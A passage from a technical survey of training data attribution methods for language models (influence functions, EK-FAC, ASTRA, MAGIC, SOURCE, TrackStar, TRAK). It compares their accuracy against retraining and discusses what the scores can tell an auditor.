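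Other abilities improved little or not at all. Accuracy at finding the most common words in a long text rose from 2.1% to 4.1%. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 26.9% to 26.6%, while training on random texts gave 28.3%. The experiment shows that RISE can filter out junk, but it does not test attribution, because one model ranked the texts and a different one was trained on them.

*For-Value* (Deng, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the head gradient without a semantic channel, on models of up to 72 billion parameters. To save computation, it keeps only the residual's entries for tokens that occur in the texts. Its justification assumes that training can move each example's hidden state independently of the others. That assumption rules out the effect that made the last-layer score fail in the small two-layer network, where training on one example moved the query's hidden state.

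The score still did well in practice. One test, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, measured how well each method retrieved sentence transformations of the same type as the query. The score's recall was 0.989, compared with 0.370 for gradient similarity over LoRA matrices in every layer and 0.148 for hidden-state similarity, so the residual made a large difference.

Deng and colleagues then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the 5% of maths problems that each method ranked highest. Accuracy was 48.3% with the head score, 42.8% with the best competing method and 47.8% with all the data. Deng and colleagues attribute the 5% beating the full set to their use of the test problems themselves as queries. On medical questions with separate test sets, the selected 5% raised average accuracy only from 59.8% to 60.3%, though the other methods' selections lowered it. These are real gains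 from selecting groups of examples, but a group can be good training data even if its members' scores are poor measures of their influence on a particular reply.

### Retraining on random subsets

RISE has been tested against retrained models once. Ran and colleagues took 2,000 examples from the low-quality-text data, drew 128 random halves of them, and fine-tuned Pythia-1B three times on each half, for 384 runs. They computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) of each method.

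| Method | LDS | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.204 | 0.188 to 0.222 |
| TrackStar, all layers | 0.178 | 0.161 to 0.195 |
| Similarity of final hidden states | 0.146 | 0.132 to 0.161 |
| TrackStar, output head only | 0.053 | 0.035 to 0.072 |
| Random scores | 0.011 | −0.008 to 0.029 |

RISE scored highest, but its lead over all-layer TrackStar is small and the intervals overlap. Restricting TrackStar to the head cut its score from 0.178 to 0.053, well below even hidden-state similarity. This suggests that RISE did well because of its other features, such as the semantic channel and the scaling, rather than because the head alone contains enough information. TrackStar's heavy compression may also have lowered the head-only score.

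All of these correlations are low, partly because retraining is noisy. The choice of data may have raised some methods' scores. Random halves of the pool contain slightly different amounts of good text, so a method can gain some correlation just by distinguishing good text from junk.

None of the RISE experiments retrains the model without the retrieved examples. It is therefore unknown whether the trigger examples that RISE ranks highest are the ones that most strengthened the trigger, or whether deleting the top-ranked junk would change a particular output.

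AirRep, another forward-only method, has broader evidence from retraining. It learns from retraining results instead of deriving its score from a gradient. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples and recorded its loss on held-out examples. They then trained a 30-million-parameter text encoder to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss on a query. A subset's score is a weighted sum of its examples' similarities to the query, with more weight on the examples most strongly related to the query.

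Sun and colleagues tested AirRep on four datasets not used to train its encoder, retraining 100 models for each dataset. The average LDS was 0.262 for AirRep, 0.185 for LoGra (an influence function on compressed gradients), 0.113 for TracIn and 0.039 for similarity of last-layer hidden states. An encoder trained only on results from the 0.5-billion-parameter model also matched the best gradient methods on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

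SafeRLHF, one of the four datasets, contains safety data with responses labelled safe or unsafe. On this dataset, AirRep scored 0.461, LoGra and an ordinary text-embedding model both scored 0.268, and last-layer hidden states scored 0.119. AirRep does not use the target model's output head, so its success does not support last-layer scores. The tie between LoGra and the text embeddings suggests that, on this kind of data, the content of the texts predicts the results of retraining about as well as the model's gradients do.

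## Kronecker-factored curvature, tested one approximation at a time

Last-layer scores replace full-model scores, which are also approximate because an influence function over all layers has to approximate the Hessian $H$, often with EK-FAC. When an EK-FAC score disagrees with retraining, the cause may be the Hessian approximation or the influence function itself. Experiments can separate the two on small networks, where the exact Hessian can still be computed.

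### From the Hessian to EK-FAC

The construction starts by replacing the Hessian with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, $G$. A network's loss curves for two reasons: the loss is a curved function of the output scores, and the output scores are a curved function of the weights. Write $u_i$ for the scores on training example $i$, $J_i$ for their derivatives with respect to the weights, $B_i$ for the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores, and $r_i$ for the residual. Then

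$$H = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i^{\top} B_i J_i}_{G} \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_j r_{ij}\, \nabla^2 u_{ij}$$

The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ keeps the first term and discards the second, which contains the curvature of the network. The discarded term is small when the model predicts every training example almost perfectly, because the residuals are close to zero. For the output head alone, it is exactly zero, since the scores $Uh$ are linear in $U$. Unlike the Hessian, $G$ never has negative curvature. It can still have flat directions, so practitioners add a small constant $\lambda$, called damping, to its diagonal before inverting it.

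Next, all terms between different layers go. This leaves one block per layer, and a computer can invert each block separately. The loss here is information about how a change in one layer can offset a change in another. Take a network with one weight in each of two layers, $f(x) = vwx$, with $v = w = 1$, squared-error loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f(x)-y)^2$, and a single training example with input 1 and target 1.5. The three matrices are

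$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_{\text{block}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Under $G$, the direction that raises $v$ and lowers $w$ by the same amount has no curvature, because the product $vw$ hardly changes. The block-diagonal matrix gives that direction the same curvature as raising both weights together.

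A single block is still far too large. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a layer with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs has a block of $(d_{\text{in}} d_{\text{out}})^2$ entries. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, that is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, or 560 terabytes at 16-bit precision.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) shrinks the block by using the outer-product form of the layer's gradient, $\delta a^{\top}$, where $a$ is the input and $\delta$ the error signal. The Gauss–Newton block is then an average of Kronecker products. The Kronecker product $A \otimes S$ replaces every entry of $A$ with that entry times the whole matrix $S$. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

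$$G_l = \mathbb{E}\big[\,aa^{\top} \otimes \delta\delta^{\top}\,\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}] \otimes \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^{\top}] = A \otimes S$$

The two factors of the 4,096-by-4,096 layer together have about 3.4 × 10⁷ entries, which take up 67 megabytes. Inverting their product requires only the inverses of $A$ and $S$. The error signals come from labels sampled from the model's predictions. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues warn in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) that using the actual training labels instead would produce a different matrix without the same properties.

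K-FAC averages the input and error terms separately, so it loses any link between the size of the input and the size of the error on the same example. Consider one weight and two examples. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and the errors are 3 and 1, both gradients are 3 and the average of their squares is 9. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared input by the average squared error, which are both 5, and gets 25. If the larger error goes with the larger input, the correct value is 41, but K-FAC still gives 25.

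EK-FAC corrects part of this error. The eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ define directions in the layer's weight space, and K-FAC's curvature along each direction is an eigenvalue of $A$ times an eigenvalue of $S$. EK-FAC keeps the directions but replaces each product with the average squared gradient measured along that direction. In the one-weight example, this gives the correct 9 and 41. With many weights, the directions may still be wrong, and rescaling does not change them. The correction requires another pass over the training data and one more stored number per weight.

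*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) cites a proof that EK-FAC is always at least as close to the true curvature block as K-FAC, measured by the squared differences between entries, but a closer approximation may not produce better attribution scores. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares attribution methods on compressed gradients and uses plain K-FAC because the eigenvalue correction did not clearly improve attribution there. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.997 to 0.9996 between EK-FAC and exact curvature in small controlled cases. This is a very close match, but the comparison involves no retraining.

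### What each step costs

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured attribution quality after every step. They trained small fully connected networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. Separate experiments varied the training time from 10 to 1,000 epochs, the depth from one to eight layers, and the width from 32 to 128 units. In each setting they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained 50 networks with different seeds on each half, 5,000 in total. They then computed the LDS for 179 query images.

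More accurate curvature generally gave better attribution. The exact Hessian had the highest LDS or tied with Gauss–Newton, followed by block-diagonal Gauss–Newton, EK-FAC and K-FAC. To measure curvature error, Hong and colleagues multiplied training gradients by each approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, and checked how far the results were from the original gradients. Methods with higher LDS had smaller errors.

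The table divides the gap between the exact Hessian and K-FAC among the four steps. In each cell, the first number is the step's percentage of the added curvature error, and the second is its percentage of the lost LDS.

| Step | 8 layers, 10 epochs | 8 layers, 100 epochs | 8 layers, 1,000 epochs | 4 layers, 100 epochs | 1 layer, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 4 / 72 | 3 / 19 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 40 | 0 / 12 |
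| Dropping terms between layers | 7 / 13 | 13 / 26 | 8 / 47 | 9 / 25 | 7 / 9 |
| Exact blocks to EK-FAC | 30 / −2 | 27 / 30 | 51 / 9 | 39 / 12 | 29 / 34 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60 / 18 | 58 / 24 | 41 / 39 | 52 / 24 | 65 / 46 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues (the last row) account for most of the curvature error and most of the loss in attribution quality. Their figures support only the claim about curvature error. Of the eight settings, which include the three widths, the eigenvalue step was the largest source of curvature error in six but the largest source of LDS loss in only two. Its share of the LDS loss was between 18% and 46%. After 10 epochs, the Gauss–Newton step added 4% of the curvature error but caused 72% of the LDS loss, so the total size of the error is a poor guide to its effect on the ranking.

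These percentages are shares of a gap whose size varies (the paper's text calls the 72% figure percentage points, but each column adds up to 100). After 1,000 epochs all the methods had similar scores, so the 47% lost by dropping the terms between layers was 47% of a small gap. The confidence intervals are fairly wide for deep networks and short training. The −2 in the table, where EK-FAC did slightly better than the exact blocks, is probably noise.

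Every method, including the exact Hessian, performed worse in deeper networks, while width mattered much less. As depth increased, the terms between layers made up more of the Gauss–Newton matrix, and K-FAC's directions matched the true ones less well. EK-FAC uses the same directions, so its correction cannot fix that mismatch.

This is a reason for caution with language models, which have dozens of layers, but Hong and colleagues did not test transformers, the architecture these models use. They note that attention, embeddings and shared weights give transformers a different curvature structure. They also cite a theoretical result that gives less reason for caution. In linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random starting weights, the terms between blocks become relatively small as the number of classes grows. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, while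 the digit networks had ten classes. It is unknown whether the result extends to deep, trained networks.

### Why exact curvature can still disagree with retraining

Before these comparisons, Basu, Pope and Feizi had already raised doubts about influence functions in deep networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They tested networks ranging from small digit classifiers to models trained on ImageNet, a very large photograph collection. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks, often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise at ImageNet scale. Accuracy also depended on the choice of test image and on weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

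Basu and colleagues suggest that one cause is the loss's many minima, because a retrained network may settle in a different one with almost the same loss but very different weights. A curvature matrix computed at the original weights cannot predict this change in the weights.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

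- **Warm start:** retraining begins from the initial weights, while an influence function describes a small move away from the finished ones.
- **Proximity:** damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the finished weights.
- **Non-convergence:** if training stopped early, further training would change the model even with no example removed, and the influence function leaves this change out.
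- **Linearisation:** the formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- **Solver error:** the computed product with the inverse curvature is inexact.

In tests on small classifiers, image networks and a two-layer transformer, the warm start, the damping and the incomplete training caused most of the disagreement. In the transformer, incomplete training contributed most. Linearisation and solver error were much smaller. Bae and colleagues therefore argue that influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of something other than retraining, which they call the proximal Bregman response. It is the set of weights $\theta$ that minimises

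$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(u_{\theta}(x_i),\, u_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(\theta, z) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

where $\theta^s$ are the finished weights and $u_{\theta}(x_i)$ are the output scores on training input $x_i$. The first term penalises changes to the finished model's predictions. For the usual classification loss, it amounts to training on those predictions in place of the original labels. The second term rewards a higher loss on the removed example $z$, and the third keeps the weights close to where they were. The result is the finished model after a push to do worse on $z$ while changing as little else as possible.

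Bae and colleagues trained networks on a tenth of a handwritten-digit dataset and removed 20 random images from the training data, one at a time. The table shows the rank correlation between the influence estimates and three versions of the true change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
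| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, a rank correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, so the first column does not rule out a weak relationship with retraining. The much higher correlations in the last column are good evidence that the estimates follow the proximal Bregman response more closely than they follow retraining.

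The distinction matters to an auditor. The forum post *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out* points out that learning an example and later unlearning it is different from never having trained on it. Suppose one early conversation taught a model to comply after a disclaimer, and that habit shaped everything the model learned afterwards. Pushing the finished model to do worse on that conversation while preserving its other predictions might leave the habit in place, whereas retraining without the conversation might prevent it.

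Bae and colleagues reply that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not need an exact match with retraining. That is reasonable for listing suspect examples, but less reassuring for an auditor who wants to know what deleting them would do, particularly since the linearisation error rose sharply with the amount of data removed.

### How much of the failure comes from the test

Some of the poor results may reflect how researchers ran the comparison. Bae and colleagues object that earlier researchers trained networks to convergence or with strong weight penalties to bring retraining closer to the influence estimate, although people seldom train networks that way. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the experiments of Basu and colleagues, starting from models that meet the convexity assumption. According to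 Hong and colleagues, Epifano and colleagues attribute part of the apparent fragility to evaluation design and find that stronger regularisation alone does not remove the fragility.

Wang and colleagues prefer the LDS to single deletions because the effect of one deletion is hard to separate from training noise. The choice of test may also explain why the findings on depth conflict. Basu and colleagues found that depth strongly affected accuracy measured against leave-one-out retraining, and Hong and colleagues found that greater depth lowered the LDS. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts they measured as distances between network outputs.

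### ASTRA

Wang and colleagues tested whether a more accurate inverse improves the LDS, using ASTRA, a method that starts from EK-FAC and improves on it. If influence functions estimated something entirely unrelated to retraining, a more accurate inverse would do little for the LDS.

Computing an influence score requires only the product of the inverse curvature matrix and the query's gradient, not the full inverse. The older method computes this product with a series. For a single number, $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$ when $a$ is between 0 and 2. With $a = 0.5$, ten terms give 1.998, close to the correct value of 2. With $a = 0.01$, a hundred terms give only 63, while the correct value is 100. The same calculation on a network therefore takes thousands of steps to be accurate in the flat directions, where the curvature is small, and stopping early has the same effect as extra damping.

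ASTRA speeds up convergence by scaling each correction with the EK-FAC inverse. Write $g_q$ for the query's gradient, $P$ for the damped EK-FAC matrix and $\alpha$ for a step size. Starting from the EK-FAC answer $x_0 = P^{-1}g_q$, each step computes

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha\, P^{-1}\big((G + \lambda I)\,x_k - g_q\big)$$

The term in brackets measures how far the current answer is from solving the damped Gauss–Newton system, and it is zero at the exact solution. Each step estimates the product with $G$ from a small batch of training data, so the method never stores $G$. In most tests, the method converged in fewer than 200 steps. Its solution accounts for interactions between layers and removes the error from the Kronecker factors, but it still relies on the Gauss–Newton approximation.

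Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with EK-FAC on small networks for tabular data and images, and on a fine-tuned GPT-2. ASTRA raised the LDS in almost every setting, to around 0.5 in many of them. Averaging the scores of several models trained with different seeds often raised it to 0.6. On ResNet-9, an image network, averaged ASTRA scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. The gain is probably smaller for language models, because EK-FAC makes extra simplifying assumptions for the convolutional layers in image networks.

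These gains are evidence that inaccurate curvature caused part of the earlier poor performance. They seem to conflict with the small solver error that Bae and colleagues found. This may be because an error too small to change a network's outputs much can still change the order of the scores. A correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 is also low enough that the other sources of disagreement could still be large.

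When Wang and colleagues restricted the scores on two image datasets to directions with high curvature, the LDS fell considerably, so the flat directions were important. Attribution methods that compress gradients to save memory may discard flat directions and lose accuracy for a reason unrelated to the choice of layer.

### Where a last-layer score fits

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) ranks methods by how closely they approximate a classical influence function. EK-FAC and ASTRA come first, then TRAK and TrackStar, which use compressed gradients, and gradient similarity comes last. An auditor can separately choose to restrict any of these methods' scores to the output head.

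Without the terms between layers, an influence function is a sum of one score per layer:

$$I(z, q) \approx \sum_{l} \nabla_l L(q)^{\top}\, (G_l + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla_l L(z)$$

EK-FAC approximates each $G_l$ and keeps every term of the sum, whereas a last-layer influence function keeps only the head's term. Both omit interactions between layers, but the last-layer score also omits the example's effect on every other layer. ASTRA can recover the interactions from the full gradients, but improving the head's curvature matrix cannot recover the other layers' gradients.

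Hong and colleagues did not test the effect of omitting layers. The closest comparison on a language model is still the RISE experiment, where TrackStar lost more than two-thirds of its LDS when restricted to the head, though compression may have caused part of the drop.

An EK-FAC score may not cover the whole model either. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) fits EK-FAC only to selected MLP layers, the fully connected layers that alternate with attention in a transformer. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* adapts EK-FAC to the weights of particular attention heads. An auditor comparing EK-FAC with last-layer results needs to check which layers each score includes.

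When training changes only the head, the comparison favours the last-layer score. The Gauss–Newton matrix is then exact and the head has no other trained layers to interact with, so Kronecker factoring is the only approximation left in the curvature. Even this factoring can be demanding for a language model, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the head's error factor $S$ alone has about a billion entries, 30 times as many as both factors of the 4,096-by-4,096 layer combined.

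## Fine-tuned GPT-2, retrained hundreds of times

EK-FAC is one of several full-model methods that an auditor could use instead of a last-layer score. In June 2026, Quirke and colleagues compared it with three others on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text and used its loss on 50 test passages as queries. They then retrained it 400 times on reduced training sets and computed each method's LDS.

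| Method | What it uses | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 |

The 95% intervals do not overlap, so the ranking is clear for this model. Methods that use more of the training run did better. A score of 0.983 is possible only if the retrained models repeat the original run's random choices, such as the order of the data. The Bergson library's trainer allows this because it can remove an example by setting its loss to zero, which leaves every batch otherwise unchanged.

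### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, introduced a way to carry out unrolled differentiation exactly on large models. The calculation runs backwards from the end of training. Write $b_t$ for the sensitivity of the query to the model's weights at step $t$. With plain gradient descent on one example at a time, it starts as the query's gradient at the finished weights, and each step back updates it:

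$$b_T = \nabla f(\theta_T), \qquad b_t = (I - \eta H_t)\, b_{t+1}$$

Here $H_t$ is the curvature of the loss at step $t$. If the step used example $z$, that example's contribution to the query is $-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t, z) \cdot b_{t+1}$. TracIn has almost the same formula but uses the query's gradient at step $t$ instead of $b_{t+1}$, so it leaves out how later training alters the effect of that step.

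Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, which starts at 0, and the query is $\theta$ itself. Training takes one step on example A, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-4)^2$, and then one on example B, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-6)^2$, both with step size 0.5. The step on A moves $\theta$ from 0 to 2, and the step on B moves it to 4. Without A, the step on B would move $\theta$ from 0 to 3, so removing A changes the result by −1.

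| Removed | Actual change | MAGIC | TracIn | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| B | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| A and B | −4 | −3 | −4 | −1 |

TracIn's score for A is its full step of 2, which ignores that the step on B would have been larger without A. The influence function gives A a score of zero because $\theta$ ended at A's target, where A's gradient is zero. Its formula assumes that training reached the minimum, which is at 5. MAGIC gives the correct effect for each example alone but not for the pair, because A's effect depends on whether B is present. TracIn is correct for the pair only because its scores add up to the total distance $\theta$ moved.

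Each backward step needs the weights from that point in training. Saving all of them would take too much space, so MAGIC saves a few and recomputes the rest. For a run of $T$ steps, it repeats about $T \log T$ steps and stores about $\log T$ states. Bergson adds a variant that stores more states, about $\sqrt{T}$, so that computation grows only in proportion to $T$.

Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that one MAGIC query in practice takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single query on a small image classifier, EK-FAC and TRAK were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC because they first have to process the whole training set. After that, each further query takes them little extra compute, while MAGIC has to start again every time. By that estimate, 50 MAGIC queries take as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs.

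### How far MAGIC's accuracy extends

Ilyas and Engstrom's own tests gave similar results on larger and smaller models. They trained a ResNet-9 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on about 300,000 instruction examples. With a random 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 on the classifier and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. Existing methods reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B.

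MAGIC's accuracy fell as the experimenters removed more data, and the decline was visible by the time they had removed 20%. The two-step example shows why. MAGIC measures the effect of slightly reducing one example's weight with all the other data in place, then extends that effect in a straight line. Interactions between the removed examples make the true response curve away from that line. Quirke and colleagues do not give the fraction of data they removed, so we can't tell from their 0.983 how well MAGIC would predict the effect of a large deletion.

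This could matter for alignment data that contains near-duplicates. Deleting one while keeping the rest may have almost no effect, so adding up their MAGIC scores would badly underestimate the effect of deleting all of them.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not cause an erratic change in the result. Many standard training recipes do not meet this condition. To make training smoother for the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant to the Adam optimiser's formula. Quirke and colleagues describe this constant as sensitive and used a value 100 times larger than in the original GPT-2 experiment. Another workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred training steps as the starting point, but MAGIC then cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps. An auditor who receives a model whose training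 was not smooth may first have to retrain it with a modified recipe.

Quirke and colleagues also used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered out most biological-weapons knowledge. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly from documents related to biosecurity, and scored every token for its effect on a test of hazardous knowledge. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on this test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This is strong evidence that MAGIC found tokens that mattered. But the experiment didn't compare MAGIC with EK-FAC or a last-layer score, so it doesn't show that an auditor needs a method that takes this much compute to find them.

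### SOURCE

SOURCE approximates unrolled differentiation using a handful of checkpoints. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divide the training run into segments and treat the average gradient and curvature as constant within each segment. Over $K$ steps of size $\eta$, an example's gradient along a direction with curvature $\sigma$ is then multiplied by

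$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

An influence function without damping multiplies the gradient's component along a direction of curvature $\sigma$ by $1/\sigma$. With $K = 100$ steps of size $\eta = 0.1$ and a curvature of 1, this factor and SOURCE's are both about 1. With a curvature of 0.001, the influence function's factor is 1,000 and SOURCE's is 9.95. The influence function is calculated as if the weights had moved all the way along this nearly flat direction, but 100 steps are far too few for that. Damping limits the factor in a similar way to SOURCE, and Bae and colleagues' formula suggests setting the damping constant, which researchers otherwise have to tune, to $1/(\eta K)$.

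A second factor, $e^{-\eta K \sigma}$, measures how much of an earlier change remains after a later segment. It is close to 0 in sharply curved directions, where later training overwrites the change, and close to 1 in flat ones. SOURCE can therefore attribute behaviour to an early stage of training, such as safety training followed by fine-tuning on other data. An ordinary influence function treats both stages as one dataset on which training has converged. Bae and colleagues tested this on image classifiers trained on one set of images and then another, and SOURCE predicted the effect of removing first-stage images better than the competing methods.

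Most of the SOURCE experiments used six checkpoints, which makes SOURCE take about six times as much compute as EK-FAC. A faster version averages the weights within each of three segments and takes about three times as much compute as EK-FAC. On GPT-2, the extra compute raised the LDS from 0.257 to 0.387, a clear improvement but still far below MAGIC's score.

Short training may explain part of EK-FAC's low score. Influence functions did worse than TracIn when Bae and colleagues trained small networks for only three epochs, but better when the networks were trained close to convergence. Quirke and colleagues copied a GPT-2 setup with only four epochs of training.

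### TrackStar and the cost of compression

TrackStar needs only the finished model and the optimiser's final state, which includes a record of recent gradient sizes. It uses that record to rescale the gradients, compresses them with random projections, corrects for curvature and scales each one to length 1. Quirke and colleagues compressed the gradient of each weight matrix to 1,024 numbers. An auditor can store the compressed gradients once and compare them with any number of queries.

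Li and colleagues measured how much compression reduces accuracy. They drew 100 random halves of the full corpus from their deletion test and trained five GPT-2 small models on each half. The table gives their results for 487 queries. It includes LoGra and LoRIF, two more influence functions that use compressed gradients. LoRIF saves space by storing each gradient matrix as a product of two thin matrices.

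| Method | LDS | Storage (GiB) | Time to answer 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 511 | 287 seconds |
| LoGra | 0.312 | 575 | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar, light compression | 0.262 | 575 | 241 seconds |
| TrackStar, heavy compression | 0.134 | 36 | 18 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 575 | 210 seconds |
| Similarity of final hidden states | 0.010 | 0.3 | 0.15 seconds |

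TrackStar's LDS roughly doubled with 16 times as much storage. EK-FAC did best because it does not compress the gradients. However, it stores only the curvature statistics, so it has to recompute every training gradient for each new batch of queries.

The gradient dot product covers many layers and takes as much storage as LoGra, yet its LDS is less than a fifth of LoGra's. The main difference is that LoGra corrects for curvature, by estimating how the other training examples counteract each change. On this model, gradients from throughout the network were not enough to predict the effects of retraining without that correction.

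### Datamodels and TRAK

Datamodels are a form of retraining-based attribution. After training on $m$ random subsets $S_1, \ldots, S_m$, the experimenter finds the list of scores $\beta$ that best predicts the query:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(\beta \cdot \mathbf{1}_{S_i} - f(S_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

The vector $\mathbf{1}_{S_i}$ has a 1 for each training example in the subset and a 0 for every other. The last term pushes most scores to zero, on the assumption that few examples matter for any one query. This procedure fits almost exactly what the LDS measures, which is why Park and colleagues describe datamodels as an "oracle" of sorts.

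Ilyas and Engstrom's GPT-2 experiment has 4,608 training passages, so retraining 400 times gives only 400 measurements for 4,608 unknown scores. That is enough to test scores from another method, but not to fit reliable datamodel scores unless very few passages matter. Datamodels do have one advantage over MAGIC, since the same retrained models can serve any number of queries.

TRAK replaces most of the retraining with a linear approximation. A network's output changes roughly in proportion to small changes in its weights, so TRAK treats each example's gradient as the input to a logistic regression, where a known formula gives accurate leave-one-out estimates. The formula requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the model has weights. As *DsDm* (2024) explains, TRAK makes the inversion feasible by shortening the gradients with random projections, and it averages over several trained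 models to reduce noise. Park and colleagues found that TRAK could match datamodels on an image task and a text-classification task while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the error that each approximation adds. The leave-one-out formula adds almost none. The linear approximation adds a lot, but the scores can still separate highly influential examples from the rest. They can lose this ability if projection leaves too few dimensions. The formal results apply to models with fewer weights than training examples, so they don't directly cover a fine-tuned language model. But the result about projection is consistent with the drop in TrackStar's LDS under heavy compression.

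### What a correlation of 0.26 supports

EK-FAC's LDS of 0.257 is well above chance but weak. If the predictions and the retrained outputs roughly follow a joint normal distribution, EK-FAC puts two random training subsets in the right order about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 94% for MAGIC. A linear prediction from EK-FAC's scores can explain about 9% of the variance in the output, which is the square of its Pearson correlation.

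The LDS uses sums of scores over random subsets of the training data. If the subsets have a fixed size and the effects of individual examples add up, the Pearson correlation between summed scores and summed effects equals the correlation between individual scores and individual effects. MAGIC's near-perfect result shows that the effects almost add up in this experiment. EK-FAC's scores therefore probably have a correlation of about 0.3 with the effects of single passages in this training run, about the same as for random groups.

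Suppose an auditor finds a training example whose score is two standard deviations above the average. Its expected effect is $2 \times 0.295 = 0.59$ standard deviations above the average effect. The effects of examples with this score vary around that value with a standard deviation of about 0.96 in the same units. If effects and scores are normally distributed, the example has about a 73% chance of having an above-average effect, compared with 50% for a random example. This is a good enough reason to read the example, but it is weak evidence that the example caused the behaviour.

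A large group of high-scoring examples allows a firmer conclusion than a single one. The average effect of 100 such examples is also expected to be 0.59 standard deviations above the overall average, but if the errors are independent, it varies by only about 0.1 standard deviations. The group would then almost certainly matter more than 100 random examples. But independence is a strong assumption. If EK-FAC overrates every long conversation, or every conversation on some topic, averaging won't remove that error.

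An attribution method with a modest correlation can still produce a useful list of top examples. LoGra's LDS on the full corpus was only 0.312, but in Li and colleagues' deletion test, removing its 128 highest-scoring blocks (about one in 1,800) raised perplexity on the query.

The scores are a poor guide to the size of an effect. The predictions of EK-FAC and TRAK were not of the right order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them against the true losses. An auditor who wants to know how much deleting data would reduce a behaviour still has to delete the data and retrain.

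### One training run or the average of many

MAGIC predicts how one particular training run would have turned out with different data, which Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model attribution. The starting weights and the order of the data are fixed, so the result depends only on the data, and a perfect prediction is possible in principle. This suits an auditor who wants to know which conversations made a deployed model behave as it does.

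A developer who plans to delete those conversations and retrain has a different question, because the new run will normally have different random choices. An example that mattered in the old run may matter less in the new one. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over several runs would answer this question too, but each extra run requires more computation for training and attribution.

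The comparison on a fixed run may also understate how well the other methods predict average effects. Some of the variation among the 400 retrained models comes from how the removed data interacted with one run's random choices, and a method that estimates average effects cannot predict that part. EK-FAC's LDS was higher in Li and colleagues' experiment, which averaged five models for each measurement but also used a different training set and removed half of it each time.

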